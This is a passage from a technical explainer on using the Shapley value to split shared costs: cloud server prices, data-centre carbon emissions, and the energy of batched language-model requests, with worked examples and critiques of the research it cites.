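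They then priced 30 workloads of five types: scientific workflows, web servers, chains of consecutive tasks, batch jobs such as backups, and MapReduce jobs, which split a large calculation into parallel parts. Charges were generally close to the utopian cost. The gap was widest for web servers, the least flexible type. Batch jobs sometimes paid less than their utopian cost, as C does in the table, paying 4 for half a day of a server that costs 12.

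When the simulated electricity price rose to as much as 2.5 times its actual level, web servers' charges increased by more than 20 per cent relative to their utopian cost, while batch jobs' charges did not. Inflexible users could still benefit from flexible neighbours. Web servers and chains were the best partners for batch jobs, apparently because the scientific and MapReduce workloads already had parallel parts that could fill gaps. Allowing workloads to start up to four hours earlier and finish up to four hours later also lowered their charges.

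These figures are what the rule would charge for a given amount of flexibility. The simulated users did not choose how flexible to be, and the provider knew the whole day's workloads in advance. A real user would have to submit a job without knowing its price, since the price depends on everyone else's jobs. Ishakian and colleagues acknowledge that predictability is an advantage of fixed prices.

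### Does it pay to be flexible?

Under proportional charges, users can regret offering flexibility. Ishakian and colleagues describe two users who each need half a server. A must run at the peak, when a server costs, say, 10. B could run alone at night for 4. The cheapest plan puts both on one server at the peak for 10. If they split this in proportion to use, B pays 5, more than it would pay alone. The Shapley value charges B 2 and A 8.

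They prove that under the Shapley value, a user who states more flexibility never pays more as a result. Whatever group the user joins, the provider can still choose the schedule it would have used without the extra flexibility, so the user's marginal cost cannot rise.

The proof does not rule out harm to other users. B runs at the peak after all, but pays 2 instead of the 5 it would have paid if it had insisted on the peak. A pays the other 3 because of an option that nobody uses. A user who needs the peak and expects A to be there therefore has a reason to claim falsely that it is flexible, at the risk that A stays away and the provider runs the job at night.

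Ishakian and colleagues also state that their approach is not subject to collusion, but the table with three jobs is a counterexample. When both B and C can move, C could pay B 3 to hide B's flexibility. B's charge would rise by 2 and C's would fall by 4, so after the payment each would gain 1, and A would pay 2 more.

### When the packing is not the cheapest

The proof about flexibility assumes that the provider finds the cheapest packing for every group. The search may not find it, and because it starts from a random assignment, two runs on the same jobs can produce different costs. Ishakian and colleagues also give limits on the error from sampling, but these limits rely on the same assumption.

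A user's marginal cost is the difference between the number of servers needed with and without that user's jobs, so a small error in either total can cause a large error in the user's charge. In a total of a hundred servers, a one per cent error is a whole server, which is more than many jobs use.

Some packing methods can need more servers for less work. *On the Monotonicity of Certain Bin Packing Algorithms* (Murgolo, 1984) gives an example for Best-Fit, which puts each arriving job on the fullest server that still has room for it. Suppose each server has 12 units of capacity and jobs of 8, 6, 5, 8, 1, 4 and 4 units arrive in that order. Best-Fit fills three servers exactly. If the first job were 6 units instead, it would share a server with the second, the later jobs would fit together less well, and Best-Fit would need a fourth server.

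Removing a job can have the same effect. If the first job is split into two jobs of 6 and 2 units, Best-Fit still uses three servers. Without the 2-unit job it uses four, so that job's marginal cost is minus one server in any order that counts it last.

The choice of method can change everyone's bill. Suppose a server costs 12 and holds 10 units, and there are two small jobs of 4 units and two large jobs of 6. The provider puts each job on the first server with enough room.

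| Packing order | Servers | Each small job pays | Each large job pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large jobs first | 2 | 5 | 7 | 24 |
| Small jobs first | 3 | 8 | 10 | 36 |

The two methods need the same number of servers for every smaller group, so the Shapley value splits the cost of the extra server equally among the four jobs. The axioms don't protect users from this waste, because they apply to whatever cost function is used. A provider could charge users the lower amounts and pay for the extra server itself, but it would have to know that a better packing existed.

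According to *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026), Best-Fit never needs more than 1.7 times the lowest possible number of servers. A provider could choose a method under which removing a job never raises the cost, so no marginal cost is negative. Murgolo proves that Next-Fit has this property, but Next-Fit considers only the most recently opened server and so wastes any space left on earlier ones. *An All-Around Near-Optimal Solution for the Classic Bin Packing Problem* (2014) describes a method that wastes less space and would have the same property after a small change. These results concern the sizes of jobs and do not cover jobs that can be rescheduled.

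### The shared assignment game

When capacity is limited, the provider also has to choose which jobs to run. *The Shared Assignment Game and Applications to Pricing in Cloud Computing* (Blocq, Bachrach and Key, 2014) models this as a market in which the servers are players too. Each buyer has a job that needs a certain amount of capacity and has a certain value to the buyer. A group's gain is the highest total value of jobs that its own servers can run. Running a server costs nothing in this model, so the players divide a gain rather than a cost.

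Blocq and colleagues use an example with two servers and three buyers to show that the core can be empty. The last column gives the Shapley value.

| Player | Capacity offered or needed | Worth of job | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | Offers 1 | – | 0.90 |
| Server 2 | Offers 2 | – | 1.98 |
| D | Needs 1 | 2 | 0.65 |
| E | Needs 1 | 2 | 0.65 |
| F | Needs 2 | 3 | 0.82 |

The best plan runs D's or E's job on server 1 and F's on server 2, for a gain of 5. A division of the gain is in the core if every group receives at least what it could produce alone. Without D, the others could still produce 5, so D must receive nothing. The same holds for E. Server 1 could produce 2 with D, so it must receive at least 2. Server 2 could run both D's and E's jobs for a gain of 4, so it must receive at least 4. Together the servers must receive at least 6, but the total gain is only 5, so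 no division is in the core.

Competition between server owners can affect whether the core is empty. If one company owned both servers, the core would include the division that gives it the whole 5, because no group can produce anything without it. Its Shapley value would be 3.00, slightly more than the 2.88 that the two servers receive as separate players.

Under the Shapley value, a buyer whose job runs pays the job's worth minus the buyer's share of the gain. If the provider runs D's job, D pays 1.35 and F pays 2.18. E's job does not run, but E receives 0.65 because the job could have run in many smaller groups. Blocq and colleagues suggest giving such buyers a discount on future use if a cash payment is impractical.

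### Fake jobs and split jobs

Paying unsuccessful buyers creates an incentive to invent jobs. E could claim that a fake job is worth 1.99, lose to D, and still collect almost 0.65. Blocq and colleagues prove that a buyer who bluffs in this way can receive at most

1/(m + 1) − 1/(n × m)

of the total gain, where n is the number of players and m is the number of servers that could run the fake job. With 50 buyers and 10 suitable servers, the limit is about 9 per cent, which is a lot for one fake job. If D does not show up, however, the provider will run E's fake job and charge for it. Blocq and colleagues show that a bluffer caught in this way loses at least 1/(m + 1) of the claimed worth.

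A buyer can also present one job as two smaller ones. In another of their examples, two servers have room for 3 units each, and three buyers each have a job that needs 2 units and is worth 30. Only two jobs fit, and each buyer's share of the gain is 7. If one buyer splits a job into equal halves, each half fits beside one of the other jobs, and that buyer's share rises to 16. The total gain also rises, from 60 to 90, so the split is useful if the job really can run in two places.

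But if one server has slightly less than 3 units of room, only half of the job runs. If half a job is worthless, the buyer loses 5.50 after paying for the half that runs and receiving compensation for the other. Blocq and colleagues argue that this risk will deter buyers who don't know everyone else's needs.

The limit they prove on splitting offers much less protection, because it allows the buyer's share to grow by a factor of up to n(n − m)/(m + 1), which is more than 270 with 50 buyers and 10 suitable servers. They acknowledge that their rule is not truthful.

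### Welfare and revenue

Blocq and colleagues simulated 50 jobs with random needs for two resources, such as processing power and memory. Each job's worth was the larger of its two needs plus a constant. They compared their rule with the single fixed price that would earn the provider the most. They approximated both the packing and the Shapley value.

Total welfare was higher under their rule, because the fixed price excluded low-value jobs even when there was room for them. The provider's revenue, which is the servers' total Shapley value, was also much higher when capacity was scarce. As capacity grew, the difference disappeared, and in some cases the provider earned more with the fixed price.

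The comparison favours the Shapley value because the simulated buyers reported honestly and the fixed price was the same for every job, regardless of size. Cloud providers charge more for larger machines, as Blocq and colleagues note. Since a job's worth rose with its size in the simulation, a price based on size would probably have collected much of the revenue that the single price missed.

### What providers charge

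There is no sign that any cloud provider has adopted either rule. *CloudPack* (Ishakian, Sweha and colleagues, 2012) presented the Boston framework at a conference and won a best-paper award there. *Strategic and operational services for workload management in the cloud* (Ishakian, 2013) described a prototype. In *The Open Cloud eXchange*, Bestavros (2014) said the exact Shapley value was impractical to calculate and still called for experiments at scale.

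Large providers reward flexibility too, but more simply. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells spare capacity at up to 90 per cent below its normal price. It once set the price by auction, but the price now adjusts gradually to long-term supply and demand, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing*. Google Cloud offers discounted machines for jobs that can wait to start (*About Flex-start VMs*) and updates these prices periodically (*Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*). Everyone who rents the same type of machine at the same time and place pays the same listed price, whether their job fills a gap or requires another server.

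The New England Research Cloud (NERC), which Boston University itself ran with Harvard, also used fixed prices. In 2024 it listed one virtual processor with 4 gigabytes of memory at 1.3 cents an hour.

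## Carbon emissions of data centres

Many cloud customers now receive an estimate of the greenhouse gas emissions that their computing causes. A company that publishes its own emissions has to include those of the cloud services it buys, so providers must divide each data centre's emissions among its customers. Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this with the Shapley value in *Fair-CO2*. The users in their system are jobs, such as programs or virtual machines, and the cost to be shared is the emissions, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent.

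A data centre's carbon emissions come from generating the electricity its servers use and from making the servers and buildings. The emissions from making the servers and buildings occur before the first job runs. Han and colleagues put these at about half of the total for the data centres of companies such as Google and Microsoft. For a server alone, Sharma and Fuerst (2024), in *Accountable Carbon Footprints and Energy Profiling For Serverless Functions*, put them at up to 20 per cent of lifetime emissions.

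### Why charging by use over time misses the peak

The international standard Software Carbon Intensity spreads the emissions from making a server evenly over its life, and assigns each job a share based on how much of the server it reserves and for how long. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora each need one server on the same days as before, and the emissions from making a server come to 12 kilograms for the six days. They need two servers at the peak, so they have 24 kilograms to divide, the same number as the peak cost of the network link. Dividing the emissions by use over time again gives Cora as large a share as Ana.

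The provider has to build enough servers for the busiest moment, and those servers exist for the rest of the month whether or not anyone uses them. Han and colleagues illustrate this with three patterns of demand that have the same peak and so need the same number of servers, although the servers are always full in one pattern and almost always idle in another. Only a job that runs at the peak can force the provider to build more. Charging by use over time treats jobs at the peak and jobs in quiet periods alike, so it gives customers no reason to move flexible work away from the peak.

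The exact Shapley value does distinguish between them. As with the network link, it charges Ana and Ben 10 each and Cora 4.

Han, Kakadia and colleagues had already calculated the exact Shapley value for six jobs that ran on one server over seven minutes, in *Towards Game-Theoretic Approaches to Attributing Carbon in Cloud Data Centers* (2024). The resulting shares differed by up to 43 per cent from shares based on energy use. Their method assigned the jobs only the emissions of the capacity they needed at their combined peak. If an operator bought a processor with 48 cores and the jobs never needed more than 42, the operator could bear the emissions of the other six. The 2025 system divides all the emissions among the jobs, including those of spare capacity.

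Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the combined peak of every possible group of jobs. This is feasible for six jobs, but not for the roughly two million virtual machines in the 30 days of Microsoft Azure cloud records that Han and colleagues used.

### Time periods as players

Their solution, which they call Temporal Shapley, applies the Shapley value to periods of time instead of jobs:

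1. The provider divides the month into periods and records the highest demand in each.
2. It calculates each period's Shapley value, as if the periods were users sharing the servers. The cost of serving a group of periods is the capacity that the busiest of them needs.
3. It sets a rate per unit of use for each period, in proportion to the period's Shapley value, and scales the rates so that the charges add up to the total emissions.
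4. It can then split each period into shorter ones and repeat the calculation, dividing that period's emissions among them.

A job pays the current rate for whatever capacity it holds. The second step is easy because servers that can handle the busiest period can also handle the others, so the runway formula applies. The rate in the third step is

rate in a period = total emissions × (value of the period) / Σ (value × use)

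where the sum runs over all periods, and use is the amount of capacity in use multiplied by time.

For Ana, Ben and Cora, the periods are the six days. All six days share the first server's 12 kilograms, and days 2 and 3 share the second server's 12 kilograms.

| Day | Servers in use | Shapley value of the day | Rate per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4.80 |
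| 4, 5 and 6 | 1 each | 2 each | 1.20 each |

Ana pays 1.20 + 4.80 + 4.80 = 10.80, Ben pays 9.60, and Cora pays 3.60. The exact shares are 10, 10 and 4.

The rate on days 2 and 3 is four times the rate on the other days, although demand is only twice as high. This is because the rate, not the day's total charge, is proportional to the day's Shapley value. If the users present on a day split that day's Shapley value, Ana would pay 10, Ben 8 and Cora 6, which is further from the exact shares overall.

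For the Azure records, Han and colleagues split the 30 days into ten periods of three days, then into periods of eight hours, one hour and finally five minutes. The calculation took 27 seconds on one core of a desktop processor. But the charges depend on how the provider chooses to split the time.

| How the provider splits the six days | Ana | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly into days | 10.8 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
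| Into two halves, then days | 10.9 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| Into three pairs, then days | 10.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Exact Shapley value | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Cora would prefer the first method and Ben the second or third. With the runway formula, a computer could easily rank all 8,640 five-minute slots in the month at once, so the provider doesn't need to split the time in stages to make the calculation manageable. With a single ranking, the provider would also have one less choice to justify.

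The provider first has to decide how much of a server's manufacturing emissions to assign to each month. Nobody knows the peak demand over a server's life until it is retired, so Han and colleagues suggest spreading the emissions evenly over that life. A quiet month then bears as much as the busy month for which the provider bought the servers, which is the same defect that the method corrects within each month.

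### Why long-running jobs pay too much

Ana pays 1.20 more than Ben under Temporal Shapley because she also uses a server on day 1. That day never affects how many servers a group needs, since Ana needs one on the next two days anyway, so by symmetry she and Ben should pay the same. The jobs' charges therefore violate the axioms, even though the Shapley values of the days satisfy them.

If Ana needed a server only on day 2, her charge under Temporal Shapley would fall to 9 and Ben's would rise to 10.50, although their exact shares would not change.

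Han and colleagues warn that their method can attribute too much carbon to long-running jobs. The method works best when each job fits within a single period. Most virtual machines last only a few minutes, but some run almost indefinitely and are assigned emissions in every period, including periods that have no effect on the peak.

Suppose ten jobs each need a server on day 1, and one of them stays until day 6. The provider needs ten servers, which account for 120 kilograms of emissions. The exact Shapley value assigns 12 kilograms to each job, because any group of jobs needs as many servers as it has members. Temporal Shapley assigns about 12.97 kilograms to the long-running job and 11.89 to each of the others.

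Han and colleagues derive a larger overcharge because their calculation divides each period's Shapley value among the jobs present instead of applying their own formula for the rate. In this example, that calculation would assign 21 to the long-running job and 11 to each of the others. They suggest a discount for long-running jobs as future work.

### Jobs that slow each other down

Two jobs on the same server compete for its memory and processor, so each may take longer than it would alone. If users pay for the time their jobs hold the server, a user can pay more simply because another job slowed theirs down.

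Han and colleagues measured how much pairs of programs slow each other down when they share a server. When a simulation of gravity ran alongside a program that finds the outline of a set of points, the simulation took 87 per cent longer and the outline program 39 per cent longer. If each program would take one hour alone and each reserves half the server, they hold their halves for 1.87 and 1.39 hours, or 3.26 half-server hours in total.

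If the simulation is counted first, it adds 1 hour. The outline program then adds its own 1.39 hours and lengthens the simulation by 0.87, for a total of 2.26. In the other order, the outline program adds 1 hour and the simulation adds 1.87 + 0.39 = 2.26. The Shapley value averages the two orders and assigns each program 1.63 hours. They split the extra time equally because the cost function contains only the total delay, not which program caused it.

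With more programs, the Shapley value also takes account of how each one would affect other possible neighbours. The outline program slowed many of its partners considerably, whereas the simulation had less effect on others. To estimate this without testing every group, Han and colleagues use records of past pairings to give each job a factor:

factor = (average slowdown suffered + average slowdown caused) × capacity reserved

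Within each period, jobs share the hardware emissions in proportion to these factors. A similar factor divides the electricity that servers use beyond their idle level. This factor uses changes in energy instead of slowdowns, and the power a job draws when it runs alone instead of the capacity it reserves.

### How close the charges come to the exact value

Han and colleagues tested Temporal Shapley on 10,000 randomly generated schedules of four to nine time steps. Jobs reserved between 8 and 96 cores for one to three steps. Each schedule had at most 22 jobs, because the exact calculation for 22 already involves about 4.2 million groups of jobs.

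The comparison included charging by use over time and a simpler rule that sets the rate at each moment in proportion to current demand. The table shows what each rule charges Ana, Ben and Cora, then how far its charges deviated from the exact value in the tests. The last column is for the job with the largest deviation in each schedule.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cora | Average deviation | Worst job |
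|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use over time | 9 | 6 | 9 | 80% | 279% |
| Rate proportional to demand | 10 | 8 | 6 | 31% | 90% |
| Temporal Shapley | 10.80 | 9.60 | 3.60 | 19% | 55% |

Most of the improvement comes from taking demand into account at all. Temporal Shapley's advantage over the simpler rule grew as schedules lengthened from four to nine time steps, with the simpler rule's average deviation rising from 24 to 38 per cent while Temporal Shapley's stayed at or below 20 per cent.

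A deviation of 55 per cent is still large for a customer who has to report the figure, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that customers care about their own footprint more than the average. No job in the tests ran for more than three steps, so the tests don't cover virtual machines that run for months. Han and colleagues also didn't compare their method with random sampling of orders, which other researchers had used to divide internet costs. Sampling can estimate the exact value for many more than 22 jobs without treating long-running jobs unfairly.

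A second test covered 10,000 sets of 4 to 100 jobs that shared servers in pairs. With the correction for slowdowns, charges differed from the exact value by 1.7 per cent on average and by about 5 per cent for the worst job. Without it, the differences were 9.7 and 31.7 per cent. Even one past pairing for each job improved the charges substantially. However, real servers often run more than two jobs at once, and the test used measurements from only one type of server.

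### A saving of 38.4 per cent

Customers who know the rates in advance can change when and how they run their jobs. Han and colleagues used the first 21 days of the Azure records to forecast demand for the other nine. The rates they calculated from this forecast were wrong by 2.3 per cent on average and 15.7 per cent at most.

In a simulated week of document searches, the operator could choose between two kinds of index. One is faster but uses more energy, while the other draws less power but needs 181 gigabytes of memory instead of 78. The operator could also change how many processor cores it used and how many searches it processed together, as long as nearly all searches finished within two seconds. Adjusting these choices to the hardware rates and the emissions of California's electricity grid reduced the job's emissions by 38.4 per cent.

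This figure is relative to using the fastest configuration all week, regardless of emissions. Han and colleagues do not compare it with a single low-emission configuration or with a flat rate for hardware, so it is unclear how much of the saving depends on Temporal Shapley.

Some of the saving may also only shift emissions from one job's account to another's. Using less electricity reduces emissions immediately, but the emissions from making the servers have already occurred. Since the shares must add up to the total, a job that lowers its share of these hardware emissions raises someone else's. Hardware emissions fall only if the provider later builds fewer servers.

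*Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (Wiesner, Lannelongue and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related objection, which Bashir and others call the sunk-carbon fallacy. If an old server carries a lower hardware charge than a new one, a customer may choose the old server even though it uses more electricity. That choice increases emissions now, while the emissions from making both servers have already happened. Bashir and others therefore recommend ignoring hardware emissions when deciding where to run a job. But customers would then have no reason to reserve less capacity other than to save electricity.

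### The Shapley value as "ground truth"

Han and colleagues call the exact Shapley value the "ground truth" and measure the fairness of other rules by how closely those rules match it. Their tests therefore measure how well Temporal Shapley approximates the Shapley value, but not whether the Shapley value is itself fair. A rule whose results differed greatly from the Shapley value would score badly even if every customer preferred it.

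As with the lecture tour, the exact value also depends on what counts as a user. If Ana's and Cora's jobs belong to the same customer, that customer's total share is 14 when each job counts as a separate user, but 12 when the customer counts as a single user. In the second case, Ben's share is also 12.

The choice of cost function makes an even larger difference. Sharma and Fuerst study serverless functions, small programs that a cloud provider starts on request. They also appeal to the Shapley value but reach almost the opposite conclusion about hardware. They spread a server's manufacturing emissions evenly over its life and divide each minute's amount equally among the functions active in that minute. For a server with 471 kilograms of manufacturing emissions and a five-year life, this is about 0.18 grams a minute. If four functions are active, each is assigned 0.045 grams, whether it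 runs once or a hundred times in that minute.

With the 24 kilograms spread evenly over six days, this rule assigns 8 kilograms to Ana, 4 to Ben and 12 to Cora. Cora's charge is three times her exact share of the peak cost because no other user shares her days. Han and colleagues' method rewards jobs for running when few others do, while Sharma and Fuerst's method rewards them for running at the same time as others.

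Both divisions follow from the axioms, but Han and colleagues ask how many servers the provider has to build, while Sharma and Fuerst take a server as given and ask who should be held responsible for each minute in which someone uses it. The first question seems more relevant to a large provider that keeps buying servers to meet growing demand, and the second to the owner of a single server with capacity to spare.

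Sharma and Fuerst also use the term "ground truth", but for a quantity they can measure. They run a recorded workload on a server, run it again without one of the functions, and divide the difference in energy by the number of times that function ran. This gives the energy each run adds when the function is counted after all the others. It leaves out the energy an idle server uses, so the functions' amounts do not add up to the server's total.

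They use these measurements to check their estimates of each function's own energy use. On a desktop computer, the estimates differed from the measurements by 1 to 40 per cent, although the proportions between functions were very similar. These errors are differences from the energy the server actually used, whereas a deviation from the Shapley value is an error only for someone who accepts the axioms and the cost function. Sharma and Fuerst call fairness in accounting for past hardware emissions subjective.

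In *CarbonShare*, Thiede, Irwin and Shenoy (2026) use the Shapley value to divide a limited emissions budget among jobs, rather than to divide emissions that have already occurred. They assume that each job's value is the amount of computing it could do and does not depend on the other jobs. Each job's Shapley value therefore equals its own value, and the rule divides the budget in proportion to computing demand.

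### What providers report

Google divides its servers' electricity use into the power they draw when idle and any further power they draw. Schneider and Mattia (2024), in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud*, explain that total idle power depends on how many servers the company has installed, which depends on how much capacity users reserve. Google therefore allocates idle power to users in proportion to their reservations, and any further power in proportion to their use of the processors.

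In one example, a group of servers draws 6 megawatts when idle, 14 during the day and 12 at night. One user has reserved all the capacity. A second user runs low-priority work in whatever capacity is free, and accounts for a quarter of processor use during the day and half at night. The first user is assigned all the idle power, and the rest is divided in proportion to processor use. The first user is therefore assigned 12 megawatts during the day and 9 at night, and the second user 2 during the day and 3 at night.

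Google's rule treats the first user's reservation as the only reason for having the servers. The second user's work takes up at most 30 per cent of the servers' capacity, so on its own it would need servers that draw about 1.8 megawatts when idle. The Shapley value would split those 1.8 megawatts equally between the two users and assign 0.9 megawatts to the second. Google's rule is the same as always counting the first user before the second, which is defensible if the second user's low-priority work would not run without spare capacity.

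Google divides shared idle power separately for each hour. If some users give up their reservations at night, the remaining users are assigned more of the idle power for those hours. Like the rule for serverless functions, this assigns more emissions to the same usage in a quiet hour, whereas Temporal Shapley assigns fewer.

Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* describes a simpler rule for emissions from making hardware. Google spreads these emissions over four years and divides them among customers in proportion to their electricity use. But electricity use is a poor guide to hardware emissions. In the server that Han and colleagues studied in 2024, making the memory caused 178 kilograms of emissions and making the processors less than 14, although processors use far more power. A customer who needs a lot of memory but little processing therefore receives too small a share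 of the emissions.

Prices are no better as a basis for dividing emissions. The processors in that server cost about 14 times as much as the memory. Yet Google Cloud uses list prices to divide each service's electricity emissions among the products that customers buy. Han and colleagues report that in 2024 Microsoft divided hardware emissions according to what customers paid.

Google Cloud calculates electricity emissions hour by hour and presents the results as useful for deciding when to run jobs. But Wiesner and colleagues point out that Google then divides the emissions among customers by their use over the whole month, so moving the same work to a cleaner hour does not lower a customer's share. In September 2026 they surveyed 50 cloud providers and found 11 that give customers emissions reports for general computing. Ten of those used methods that ignore the time of day. The eleventh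 was Oracle, whose documentation does not make clear whether its method does. None of the ten specialist providers of graphics processors in the survey reported emissions to individual customers.

Han and colleagues wrote that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, did not attribute hardware emissions to customers, but its current methodology includes both hardware and buildings. The reports still give little detail. Wiesner and colleagues examined six months of reports for a web service on AWS and found 67 to 96 per cent of its emissions in a category called "Other".

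Customers could not apply Temporal Shapley themselves, because they would need to know the demand from everyone who shares the servers. Wiesner and colleagues ask providers to publish such data. They propose that customers estimate the emissions from their own electricity use and then divide the rest of the reported total among their jobs. For the part that depends on capacity, they list three possible rules but do not choose one: the Shapley value, equal division, and assigning more emissions to jobs that run at busy times.

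To illustrate the last of these, they simulated a language-model service over three days. The charge for capacity varied from 16 to 139 grams per million tokens (the small pieces of text that such models process). A uniform charge would have been 72 grams.

The Green Software Foundation's *Cloud Tenant Carbon Allocation* notes that providers have no agreed method for dividing hardware and other supply-chain emissions among customers. The foundation planned to bring providers and customers together in June and July 2026 to draft requirements for a standard. In October, Wiesner and colleagues still found no common standard.

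## Language-model requests batched on one GPU

A company that serves a language model runs many customers' requests on the same graphics processor (GPU) at once. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes the two phases of a request. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt, usually in a single pass, and stores intermediate results for every token in a cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token needs a new pass that reads the cache.

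The GPU has to load the model's weights from memory in every pass, however many requests the pass serves, so servers combine requests into batches. Under continuous batching, a request can join between any two passes, and it leaves as soon as its answer is complete. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Ramani and Tantawi's fitted values give approximately

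milliseconds per pass = 6.68 + 0.0201 × (tokens processed) + 0.0000552 × (cached tokens read)

The first term, like the daily charge for Ana, Ben and Cora's machine, is the same for one request as for many. A request that runs alone is assigned all 6.68 milliseconds per token. If eight requests in the same pass split that time equally, each is assigned 0.84 milliseconds.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests in which raising the load from 1 to 16 requests a second increased output from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, while GPU power rose only from 662 to 802 watts. The whole system's energy per token fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules. The energy a request accounts for therefore depends on the other requests in the batch.

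### Measuring every group of eight

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, measured the energy used by smaller groups of requests, whereas in most of the earlier cases someone had to estimate what smaller groups would have cost. Their system, JouleShare, takes eight requests and runs each of the 255 groups they can form. During each run, it samples the GPU's power every 100 milliseconds, subtracts the power the GPU draws when idle, and adds up the rest. It then calculates each request's exact Shapley value from these measurements.

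They did this for 80 groups of eight requests, using four models and four kinds of work: chat, tasks with long documents, step-by-step reasoning, and an artificial mix of short and long prompts. They tested each group both as a static batch, with all requests starting together, and under continuous batching, with requests arriving half a second apart, for a total of 40,800 runs. In the static tests, a group used an average of 1,989 joules when its eight requests ran together and 8,532 joules when they ran one at a time. The corresponding averages in the continuous-batching tests were 2,545 and 8,286 joules.

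Each user sharing the cost is defined as a prompt, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Even with random sampling turned off, the length of an answer often changed with the other requests in the batch, in one case by 305 tokens. Luo and colleagues estimated that holding the lengths constant would change the Shapley shares only slightly.

They measure how far a rule departs from the Shapley value by

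error = Σ |charge to i − Shapley value of i| / energy of the whole group

For Ana, Ben and Cora, charges proportional to days used were 27, 18 and 27, and the Shapley value was 24, 12 and 36. The absolute differences add up to 18, so the error is 18/72, or 0.25. This counts every misplaced unit twice, once for the user who pays too much and once for the user who pays too little, so an eighth of the bill was charged to the wrong users.

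| Rule for dividing the energy | Error, static batch | Error, continuous batching |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to tokens | 0.440 | 0.458 |
| In proportion to energy when run alone | 0.163 | 0.207 |
| Model trained on the measurements | 0.116 | 0.177 |

Charging by tokens assigned 22 to 23 per cent of the energy to the wrong requests. The second rule, which Arcep chose for French mail, is more accurate, but it requires knowing how much energy each request would have used alone, and a busy server cannot run every request alone to find out.

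These averages depend on the mix of work. In static batches, the token rule's error averaged about 0.12 for chat, where the requests were fairly similar, and 0.78 for the artificial mix. A service that handles only chat would have much less reason to replace the token rule. Measurement noise does not explain the errors, because repeated runs of the same group differed by only about 1 per cent in energy. Two other types of GPU gave similar results.

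### Why token counts overcharge long prompts

The largest error in a static batch occurred in a group with one very long prompt.

| Prompt tokens | Output tokens | Charge by tokens (J) | Shapley value (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,254 | 377 | 2,528 | 975 |
| 1,017 | 512 | 448 | 932 |
| 442 | 512 | 279 | 862 |
| 39 | 376 | 122 | 533 |
| Four short requests, 492 in all | 276 in all | 225 | 299 |
| **Total** | | **3,601** | **3,601** |

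The first and fourth requests have answers of almost the same length. The first has 8,215 more prompt tokens, which raise its Shapley value by 441 joules, or about 0.05 joules per token. The fourth, which is nearly all output, has a Shapley value of about 1.4 joules per output token. The token rule assigns 0.29 joules to every token, prompt or output.

Prompt tokens use little energy each because the GPU processes them together, so thousands can share one loading of the weights. Each output token in a request needs a separate pass, shared only with other requests in the batch. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured both phases with Llama-3.1-8B on an H200, a related GPU. For 16 requests with 2,048-token prompts, processing all the prompts and generating the first token of each answer took 1,028 joules.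 Generating another 511 tokens for each request took a further 10,427 joules. That is about 0.03 joules per prompt token and 1.3 joules per output token.

Companies that sell access to language models charge separately for input and output, so Luo and colleagues' equal weighting of the two describes energy reports better than price lists. But even if an output token counted four times as much as a prompt token, the request with the long prompt would be assigned 1,905 joules, about twice its Shapley value of 975. If an output token counted 25 times as much, the request's share would be 1,034 joules, close to the Shapley value.

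### No fixed weights can be right

The best ratio between the two weights also changes with batch size. Suppose a request has a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, and the requests in each pass share the pass's fixed time equally. By Ramani and Tantawi's formula, writing the answer takes about 250 times as much GPU time as reading the prompt if the request runs alone, 45 times as much in a batch of eight, and about 10 times as much in a batch of 64.

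Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, prove that no meter can avoid this problem. They list three properties that a customer or operator might want:

- The charge for several requests is the sum of the charges for each.
- A request's charge does not depend on which other requests the server is handling.
- The charges always match the cost.

Suppose a server handles ten identical requests, either in one batch or one after another. Under the first two properties, the total charge must be the same in both cases. But running the requests separately costs more, because the GPU loads the weights ten times as often, so the total charge cannot equal the cost in both cases.

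A fixed price per token lacks the third property, so the operator bears the risk that batches will be small. The Shapley value lacks the second because it divides a bill rather than setting a price, so customers cannot know their charge when they send a request. An operator can also rent out a share of the GPU's time instead of charging for individual requests.

Aun and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the meter counts usage in a fixed unit that weights prompts and output separately, and the operator later applies a rate that depends on how full the batches were. In their simulations, the mispricing of tenants (the customers who share a server) fell from a factor of 7.36 under flat token counting to 2.39 with the fixed unit, and to 1.06 after the later adjustment.

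### Charging while the server runs

A working server cannot replay 255 groups to produce a bill, so Luo and colleagues trained a model, JCalib, to predict Shapley shares. JCalib is a linear formula that uses each request's prompt, output and total token counts, their logarithms, and their size relative to the rest of the group. It replaces negative predictions with zero and scales the others so that they add up to the measured energy.

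The formula could be much simpler. With only two weights, one for prompt tokens and one for output tokens, the errors were 0.129 and 0.199, compared with 0.116 and 0.177 for the full version. When the researchers fitted the two weights to the total energy of whole batches instead, the errors rose to 0.367 and 0.335, because one total per batch gives too little information to separate the energy used to read prompts from the energy used to write outputs. The resource-intensive measurements therefore reduce the errors more than the formula's extra terms do.

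JCalib also worked on models it had not seen in training, with an error of 0.127 in static batches, and on new kinds of work, with an error of 0.185. A group of 16 requests has 65,535 possible subgroups, so Luo and colleagues estimated the Shapley value for groups of that size from 200 to 400 sampled orders per group on an H100. For these groups, JCalib's errors were 0.197 and 0.283, compared with 0.475 and 0.512 for token counts. These four figures include sampling error in the estimated Shapley values.

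In a live service, requests come and go continuously, so there is no natural group of eight. Luo and colleagues would divide time into accounting windows:

1. The server measures the GPU's energy in each window.
2. It treats all requests active in the window as one group and counts the tokens each of them processed in that window.
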